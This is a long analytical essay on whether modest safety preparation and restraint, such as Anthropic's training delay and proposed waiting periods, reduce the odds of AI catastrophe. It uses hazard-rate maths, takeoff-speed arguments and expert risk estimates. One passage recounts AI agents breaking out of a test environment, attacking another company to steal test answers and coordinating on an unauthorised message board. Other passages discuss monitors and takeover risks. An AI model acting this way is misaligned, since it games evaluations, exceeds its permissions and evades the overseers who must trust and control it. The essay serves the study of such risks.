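# Do modest preparation and restraint in early advanced AI development change the odds of catastrophe?

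## The question and the concepts it needs

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next AI model. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of a handful of frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. It had planned to begin in November with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, but will now begin in January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security and better alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), and that no incident had forced the decision. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will wait longer if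 its safety work has not gone well enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Leading AI researchers count a permanent loss of human control among the extreme risks of advanced AI, but people who take the risk seriously disagree about whether modest preparation and restraint would change the odds of catastrophe. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the odds depend on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can see inside them and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. The mathematician Olle Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 would not remove the danger, he argues, so the driver has to stop. After seeing the details of Amodei's plan, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies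 how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. His comparison assumes that the driver would not see the edge in time at either speed, and much of the dispute is about whether that is true.

### Preparation, restraint and the size of a step

Anthropic's decision combines preparation and restraint. Preparation is the safety research, testing, security, oversight and institution-building that people do before the most dangerous systems exist. Here it includes the work on guarding the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and which a thief could copy. Restraint is deliberately developing or using stronger AI later than one could, in this case by putting off the training run.

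Preparation and restraint can each happen without the other. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory ideas from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, includes a pause during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. That would be restraint with next to no preparation, at least inside the companies. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of such rules, also considers the reverse, a "safety floor" that moves computing power from serving customers to safety research without changing the work on stronger models. Some preparation need not slow anyone down. For example, the think tank IFP wants Congress to give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and to make companies more open about how they manage the risks of automating AI research.

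The other distinction is size. A marginal change is a small addition to what people are already doing, and the opposite extreme is a complete halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt by international agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. Most current proposals fall between these extremes. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period. A waiting period bars a company from using a new frontier model to build its successors for a set number of days, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90. The AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), goes much further and would hold back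 superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, until 2040.

An argument for a step of one size does not necessarily support a step of another. Someone might think that a halt would remove most of the danger but that a six-week delay would remove none. Amodei holds nearly the opposite view, wanting to slow down but calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. If the deal failed, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. A supporter of a halt may therefore also need to know how much one more month would reduce the danger.

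### Catastrophe, misalignment and takeoff

Catastrophe here means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan counts the loss of control, whereas *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. A world in which AI systems held power permanently but treated people tolerably would therefore be a catastrophe only under Gan's definition. Serious harm from which people can recover meets neither definition. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The intrusion alarmed the industry, but according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*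 (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face detected and contained it on its own.

It does illustrate misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' skill, but the models pursued a high score instead. Gan assumes the danger rises with capability for two reasons: a more capable model is more likely to pursue unintended goals, and it is better able to escape control. The second reason is nearly true by definition, but the first is an assumption about how training will turn out. Readers who reject that assumption will find the later calculations too pessimistic.

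The early advanced AI period is the years in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to outperforming top human experts at nearly all mental work. The period is distinctive because better models speed up the research that produces still better ones, a feedback loop often called recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides this research into two skills: coding, which lets a company run experiments faster, and research taste, which is the ability to choose good directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. An AI with enough of both would make human researchers unnecessary. If a misaligned model were in charge of the research, it could sabotage the work or shape the next model to suit its own goals.

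Takeoff is the stretch of rapid progress that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. The classic definition runs from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence, and both of those terms are slippery, as Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, points out. Two milestones from the AI Futures Project give takeoff firmer ends:

- **Automated Coder**, the start, is an AI that can fully automate an AI project's coding and replace its whole coding staff.
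- **Top-expert-dominating AI**, the end, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In the project's worked example, getting from one to the other takes 1.5 years at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The project presents these figures as illustrations and describes both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as highly uncertain. The figures still need scrutiny because Gan calibrates a whole model to them. In 2025, the project simulated the later part of takeoff, with outcomes ranging from a burst lasting months to an acceleration that stalled until more computing power became available.

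On the present evidence, "early" means roughly now and the next few years. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, and put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of the group's model-based forecasts had put the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November below 4 percent. Since the forecasts changed so much in that time, they could also change back.

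### Counting danger by the month

To compare a fast path with a slow one, it helps to count danger by the month. The hazard rate, the measure that Gan uses, is the monthly chance of catastrophe at a given moment, provided that the world has escaped it so far. Adding up the months gives the cumulative hazard, so a rate of 0.01 a month for a year makes 0.12. The probability of catastrophe within the year is a little under 12 percent, because the later months matter only if the earlier ones went well. To get the exact figure, cut the year into n short slices, each with a hazard of H/n, where H is the cumulative hazard. The chance of getting through every slice is (1 − H/n)^n, and this approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

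P = 1 − e^(−H)

With H = 0.12 this comes to about 11 percent.

The rule can also convert a probability into a hazard. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, or an average of nearly 0.08 a month over an 18-month takeoff. If safety work halved that hazard, the probability would fall from 75 to 50 percent, a drop of 25 percentage points and a third of the original risk. In the milder example, halving the hazard lowers the risk from about 11 percent to about 6, which is only about 5 points but nearly half of the original risk. Whether a measure "noticeably" lowers the danger can therefore depend on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a share of the original risk.

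Hazard has two sources, a distinction Gan credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. One is state risk, the danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of AI capability. The longer people use a model, for example, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

Step risk is the danger that comes with each advance in capability because nobody yet knows the properties of the stronger model. It depends on how far the frontier moves, regardless of how fast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a similar idea "transition risk."

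This is a problem for supporters of restraint, because slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause postpones step risk while state risk continues to accumulate. On this accounting, delay by itself slightly increases total risk, so any benefit must come from what people do with the time. The value of delay therefore depends on safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard rate of later systems. As Gan observes, nobody has measured this.

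Another useful measure for thinking about effort is the log odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Even chances give log odds of zero, and each doubling of the ratio adds about 0.69. A doubling raises a 50 percent chance of success to 67 percent, but a 99 percent chance only to 99.5 percent. The same gain in log odds therefore adds far more probability in the middle of the range than near the ends.

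### From "pause" to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The labs carried on. In 2025 the institute went further, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked for much less. It called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", since competition discourages any company or country from slowing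 down alone, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* praised the letter for separating preparing to slow down from actually doing it, while Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said it downplayed the danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading accelerationist, conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project soon defined "pacing" as controlling when AIs above a specified capability level come into being, and attached numbers to it. In September Amodei also argued for pacing, saying that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, as quoted in Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026).

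### The links from effort to outcome

A six-week delay at one company lowers the chance of catastrophe only if several steps go right in turn, and a failure at one step can cancel the gains from the others.

1. Does AI progress come gradually enough for people to notice trouble and respond to it?
2. How likely is an early catastrophe in the first place? If the chance is close to zero or close to certainty, a small step has little to work on.
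3. How far does extra effort improve the odds, and does the first bit of effort do more than the last?
4. How much later do dangerous capabilities arrive when a company holds back? A six-week delay to one training run need not delay them by six weeks, and Lifland's modelling puts the median at two or three days.
5. How much does a month of safety research lower the hazard rate of later systems?
6. When is that month worth most, before takeoff or late in it?
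7. What do rivals do in the meantime? A front-runner's lead is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival, and restraint uses up some of it unless the rival slows down too.
8. If AI development is already on a course that ends in catastrophe, can a modest step still change the outcome, or does it only change the date?

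## Why gradual progress might give people time to respond

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, people can learn from weaker systems before they have to control stronger ones. Much of the hope for modest preparation depends on this. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made an influential case for expecting gradual progress. *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that building a slightly worse version of something is usually easier than building the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI first. Christiano expected even that version to transform the economy and the balance of military power. He defined this gradual path, or "slow takeoff", as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

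OpenAI based a strategy on a similar expectation. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems and learning from operating them, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give the public and policymakers time to understand what was happening. The strategy also suits OpenAI commercially, because the company earns money by releasing models, so the argument for it deserves scrutiny.

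Gradual progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises smoothly but steeply. In the researcher Tom Davidson's model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Smooth progress means there will be intermediate systems, but people may not have long to study them.

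### The steps and what they assume

According to this argument, a weak system first misbehaves in a small way that resembles how a stronger one would misbehave in a large way. Somebody notices and tells people who can act. Researchers study the fault in the real system and test fixes, while companies and governments change their rules. The world is then slightly better prepared for the next generation of models, and the cycle repeats.

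Perhaps the most fragile assumption is that small failures resemble large ones. This is plausible for a habit like cheating on tests, which a model can show at any level of skill, but much less so for a model that behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving. Such a model would give people no small failures to learn from, and it might first visibly misbehave when it was strong enough to succeed.

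Noticing problems depends on somebody looking in the right place, and on a company being willing to hear bad news about its own product. Practising on real systems helps only if remedies for today's models still work on later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks this has only recently become reasonable to expect. A pause in 2023 made little sense to him because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

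Institutions also need time to adapt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into perhaps a decade, while people still deliberate at roughly their usual speed. About six and a half years passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. At ten times the pace, governments would have had about eight months. They conclude that people have to prepare for some problems in advance, because those problems will arrive before AI is good enough to help solve them.

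Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. They therefore think people have more time to respond than capability trends suggest. They want to use that time to build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they do not think aligning models can be enough. Their argument is strongest for harms that spread as organisations adopt AI, like the disruption of a profession, and weaker for a model that escapes from a laboratory, which could cause harm without anyone adopting it.

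The last assumption is that preparation accumulates faster than danger. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every T months, and people need R months to get from the first sign of a problem to a working remedy. They are better prepared for the next generation only if R is smaller than T. Restraint lengthens T, and preparation, such as having monitors running and investigators ready before anything goes wrong, shortens R. A modest change in either could matter a good deal when R and T are close, but would matter much less when R is several times T.

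*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well than a fast one, but not unambiguously safer, partly because AI would cause large economic and social upheaval well before it could threaten human survival. People would therefore have to respond during that upheaval.

People can also use a belief in gradual progress to argue for less caution. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later called this "outsized caution" that came from imagining advanced AI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the staged release had followed the gradual approach, and that many safety experts had welcomed it given what people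 knew at the time.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several of these assumptions at once. About 700 AI agents, each a copy of a model working on its own, attacked the company directly over six days, whereas earlier accounts described one or two. Some 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) took these figures from METR's investigation.

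OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot", meaning a failure that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm is possible. Amodei agrees, and thinks a group of agents that was equally misaligned but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Nobody can check this forecast yet, but the incident fits the first step of the argument fairly well, since the agents showed a recognisable kind of misalignment before they were strong enough to do lasting damage.

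As early as late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and models reaching the internet against the rules. The company concedes that it handled the warnings poorly and should have responded to some of them sooner. It already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Even so, modest preparation could plausibly fix the most obvious failures, since switching on monitoring and escalating a worrying report require no scientific breakthrough.

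### What changed afterwards

The changes inside OpenAI have the clearest link to the incident, because the company cites it as a reason. It also cites the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, so the incident may not explain all of the changes. By late August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It had moved staff to security and alignment and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It also required monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above a certain level of ability used tools in training or testing, and set clearer rules on who may stop a run. These were changes in practice, though the evidence is mostly OpenAI's own account, and some promised security upgrades were unfinished.

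METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also independently investigated why the models had misbehaved and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR wanted to make such investigations routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes its plan for companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, though this was still only a proposal.

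Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is the incident, and the other is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Some of what he now asks for is older than either. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he also wanted mandatory testing by outsiders, with power for the government to block a release. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, which also predates the incident, looked forward to an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed". Amodei's September essay added the call to slow down now.

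In the essay, Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, a team of outsiders with ongoing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei points to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the firms they oversee. METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic, from August to October, was a limited version of this. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions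 about risk freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Governments acted later. On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. That month the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Both steps followed the incident, but also the employees' open letter and a summer of unusually fast progress, so the order of events does not show that the incident caused them. In early December both were still mostly promises. Outside audits could not begin until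 the companies hired auditors, and the channel would remain unproven until one side used it to report something embarrassing.

### Whether warnings change enough

Nate Soares expected little from such episodes. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Governments did not respond by banning gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Soares thought this research should be easier to deal with than AI, because few people have much money at stake in it, while a large industry wants to build advanced AI. Since governments had not managed the easier problem, he saw no reason to expect them to do better with AI.

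This comparison somewhat understates how useful warning shots could be. Scientists still dispute whether laboratory research had anything to do with the pandemic, whereas OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own models and admitted it within days. The American government also did eventually act, suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in a May 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, and a response that slow would come too late if new generations of AI arrive every few months.

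Events in 2026 also partly support Soares. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, but none prompted a response as large as the one that followed the Hugging Face attack, which hit another company. Mowshowitz observes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that as details emerged, many people became far more alarmed about both the models and the operational supervision inside the laboratories. Yet Amodei concedes that the episode is easy to dismiss, because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. An accident would probably have to be worse to persuade everyone, but a sufficiently bad one would itself be a catastrophe rather than a warning.

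How damaging this is depends on what the warning was supposed to achieve. Soares wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and everything done since July falls far short of that. Delaying a training run by a few weeks, or adding monitoring where there was none, is much easier, and OpenAI took steps of this size within about two months of discovering the attack. The incident is therefore reasonable evidence that warnings can produce modest steps, but very little evidence about whether those steps are enough.

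### Whether the time is shrinking

A company that responds faster than it used to may still fall behind if its models also improve faster. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is therefore a serious problem for the argument that gradual progress gives people time to respond. METR reviewed employee surveys and data on computing power, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the speedup.

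The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how much AI models can improve while people respond to a problem. About three months passed between the first signs in late May and OpenAI's full public account in late August. If OpenAI's models were improving at twice the old rate, they made six months' worth of progress by earlier standards in that time. The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Across that range, the models would have made between a little over three and nearly nine months of progress at the old rate.

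Research inside the laboratory may have sped up by more than the headline figure. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, starts from a doubling in the pace of progress and estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and the total doubles from two units to four while compute still supplies one, then the contribution from algorithms must have tripled. Cotra's estimate is that algorithmic progress has sped up two to three times. Better algorithms depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra then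 adjusts for the easy discoveries running out and reaches a figure of perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's tenfold estimate, though such self-reports are weak evidence. If Cotra is roughly right, a researcher there does ten days' work in the time a regulator does one. A naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year.

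There are decent reasons to doubt that extrapolation. Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Progress could slow once the open-ended parts of research become the bottleneck. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no sign of such a bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

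Faster AI progress might also shorten the time people need to respond, because safety researchers can use the same AI tools to find and fix faults. Technical fixes could then keep up if safety research speeds up about as much as other AI research. The tools help much less with responses that depend on legislatures, courts or public debate.

The finding also shows how late people can notice a change of pace. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold in 2026, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Anyone looking only at publicly available models could have argued that little had changed apart from one jump. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe.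 But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Nearly four months passed between mid-July and the review's publication. Evaluators with permanent access could have shortened that gap, so having them in place is one of the more promising small steps, provided they are free to publish what they find.

### When slow change is the danger

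*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, challenges the more basic assumption that slow change is safe. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's participation. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so ordinary people have some leverage even where their formal rights are weak. AI could remove that need one task at a time, without a break-in or a sudden seizure of power. A state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, would have less reason to keep its citizens content.

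Each replacement could look sensible to whoever made it, because a firm or government that kept using people would lose ground to rivals that replaced them. The losses would also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and a weakened public would find it harder to vote for protection. Eventually people might be unable to regain control, which would be a catastrophe even if no AI system had ever disobeyed an order. People could not rely on a warning shot to prompt a response, because there may never be one.

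Gabe and Shimi (2026) offer a related reason for pessimism in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*. They argue that destructive uses of a new technology are easier to find than constructive ones, so each technology brings a period of shock until laws and customs catch up. They also argue that society can no longer consistently absorb such shocks. If they are right, institutions start each round still dealing with the previous one rather than better prepared.

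Neither argument shows that faster change would be better. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition and the declining need for people drive disempowerment, and both would operate at high speed too. Slower change at least leaves time to watch for the trend, for example in the share of income that goes to workers or the number of public decisions officials hand over to AI, and to pass laws while voters still have leverage. Kapoor and colleagues would add that organisations are slow to change and that institutions are a source of stability, which should delay the process, though an organisation run largely by AI might change faster. The objection does affect which preparation is worth doing. Research that makes a model reliably follow its operator's instructions would do little against gradual disempowerment, and might even hasten it, because a firm will more readily replace its staff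 with a system it trusts.

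## Estimates of the probability of an early catastrophe

Globaia's online collection *How It Could Go* lists published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe that range from zero to near certainty. Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions.

The best-known survey figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which covered 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity at 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

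AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers. According to Globaia, the median was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023. This doubling is probably less dramatic than it sounds. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest change in opinion, or in who replies, can move the median directly from 5 to 10 percent.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential, and that differently worded questions can produce substantially different answers. Building AI systems also gives people little practice at predicting what societies will do with them.

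In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have a good record of predicting world events, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent. AI experts put it at 3 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill carries over to a forecast for 2100. The figures are also old, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found in spring 2026 that both groups on its current panel had within nine months raised their expectations of AI's impact.

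The Forecasting Research Institute's newer forecasts include harms well short of extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave a roughly 25 percent chance that, if AI progress was rapid, two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040. That would be terrible, but people could still recover from it.

In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, a figure now mainly of historical interest. The highest number in the table below is the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed.

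| Who made the estimate | Event | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No date in the main question | None | 5 to 10% (medians) |
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Outcomes of the same kind | No date | None | 10% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| AI experts, same tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
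| Samotsvety, 2022 | AI takeover | 2100 | None considered here | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | End of a 1.5-year takeoff | Full speed | 75% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Irreversible AI takeover | End of takeoff | Regulation that caps risk | About 40% |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The most obvious difference is in the events being forecast. A permanent takeover that left everyone alive would count in the AI Futures Project's forecast but not in the tournament's, so someone who expects such a takeover could give a very high probability for the first and a very low one for the second without contradiction.

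The conditions an estimate assumes can matter even more. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a one in ten chance of a takeoff as fast as the AI Futures Project describes, and no danger otherwise. If the researcher accepted the project's 75 percent estimate of the risk from such a takeoff, the overall risk would be 7.5 percent, in the middle of the survey's range. Part of the gap between 7.5 and 75 percent may therefore be a disagreement about how fast AI will improve rather than how dangerous a fast takeoff would be.

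Unconditional estimates also reflect what forecasters expect people to do. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists disagreed about what to expect. Some read Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that governments would soon restrict dangerous models, while others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action. A forecaster might give a low estimate because they expect companies and governments to be careful, so it would be circular to use that estimate as an argument against being careful.

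It is difficult to say how much of the stated risk falls in the early advanced AI period. All of the AI Futures Project's does, because its figures cover nothing else. The researchers' 10 percent has no date, so nobody can divide it up by period. For the tournament, Globaia converts the risk P by 2100 into a yearly risk p by assuming that p stays the same for 75 years:

1 − P = (1 − p)^75

If the risk is the same every year, the experts' 3 percent becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, and an early period of five years would carry about 0.2 percent, a fifteenth of the total. But the risk is unlikely to stay constant while AI goes from assisting researchers to outperforming them. An expert who thought almost all the risk came from that transition would assign nearly all of the 3 percent to it. The published totals are therefore consistent with an early share anywhere from a small fraction to almost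 all of the risk.

People also disagree about when the early period will come. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that AI would match humans at all tasks by 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a median of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Combining that median with the project's 75 percent estimate gives a risk of about 38 percent from takeoffs that begin by the end of 2028, if they all run at full speed. On the surveyed researchers' timelines, most of the danger would come later, leaving more time to prepare.

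### Multiplying the ways survival could fail

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an estimate out of smaller judgments. The three philosophers describe four ways in which humanity could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
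- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure. One of their examples is an "alignment fan", who gives a technical plateau a 10 percent chance of success, a cultural plateau 20 percent, alignment 50 percent and oversight 40 percent. The chances of failure are then 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent:

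0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216

The alignment fan should therefore put the probability of destruction at 21.6 percent. Each safeguard's chance of success assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. For instance, the 40 percent for oversight is the chance of controlling extremely powerful AI systems after alignment has failed. Anyone who imagines supervising today's models instead will probably pick too high a number.

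The result depends heavily on the inputs. Giving each story a 10 percent chance of success yields a 66 percent risk, 50 percent yields 6.25 percent, and 90 percent yields 0.01 percent. Cappelen and colleagues consider the 90 percent figure unreasonably confident and conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind is 80 percent likely must still be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will succeed to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

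Multiplying the probabilities also makes it easy to calculate how much a modest improvement would reduce the risk. If better monitoring raised the alignment fan's estimate of the chance of successful oversight from 40 to 50 percent, the total risk would fall by a sixth, from 21.6 to 18 percent. The reduction would be a sixth whatever the probabilities for the other three stories, as long as the improvement didn't change them.

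Preparation that prevents a small disaster could make a ban on further research less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. But the effect on the chance of a ban would have to be large to cancel the benefit of preparation. In the alignment fan's case, that chance would have to fall from 20 to 4 percent to cancel the gain from better oversight. Cappelen and colleagues also say that preventing a given accident may make a negligible difference to the chance of a ban.

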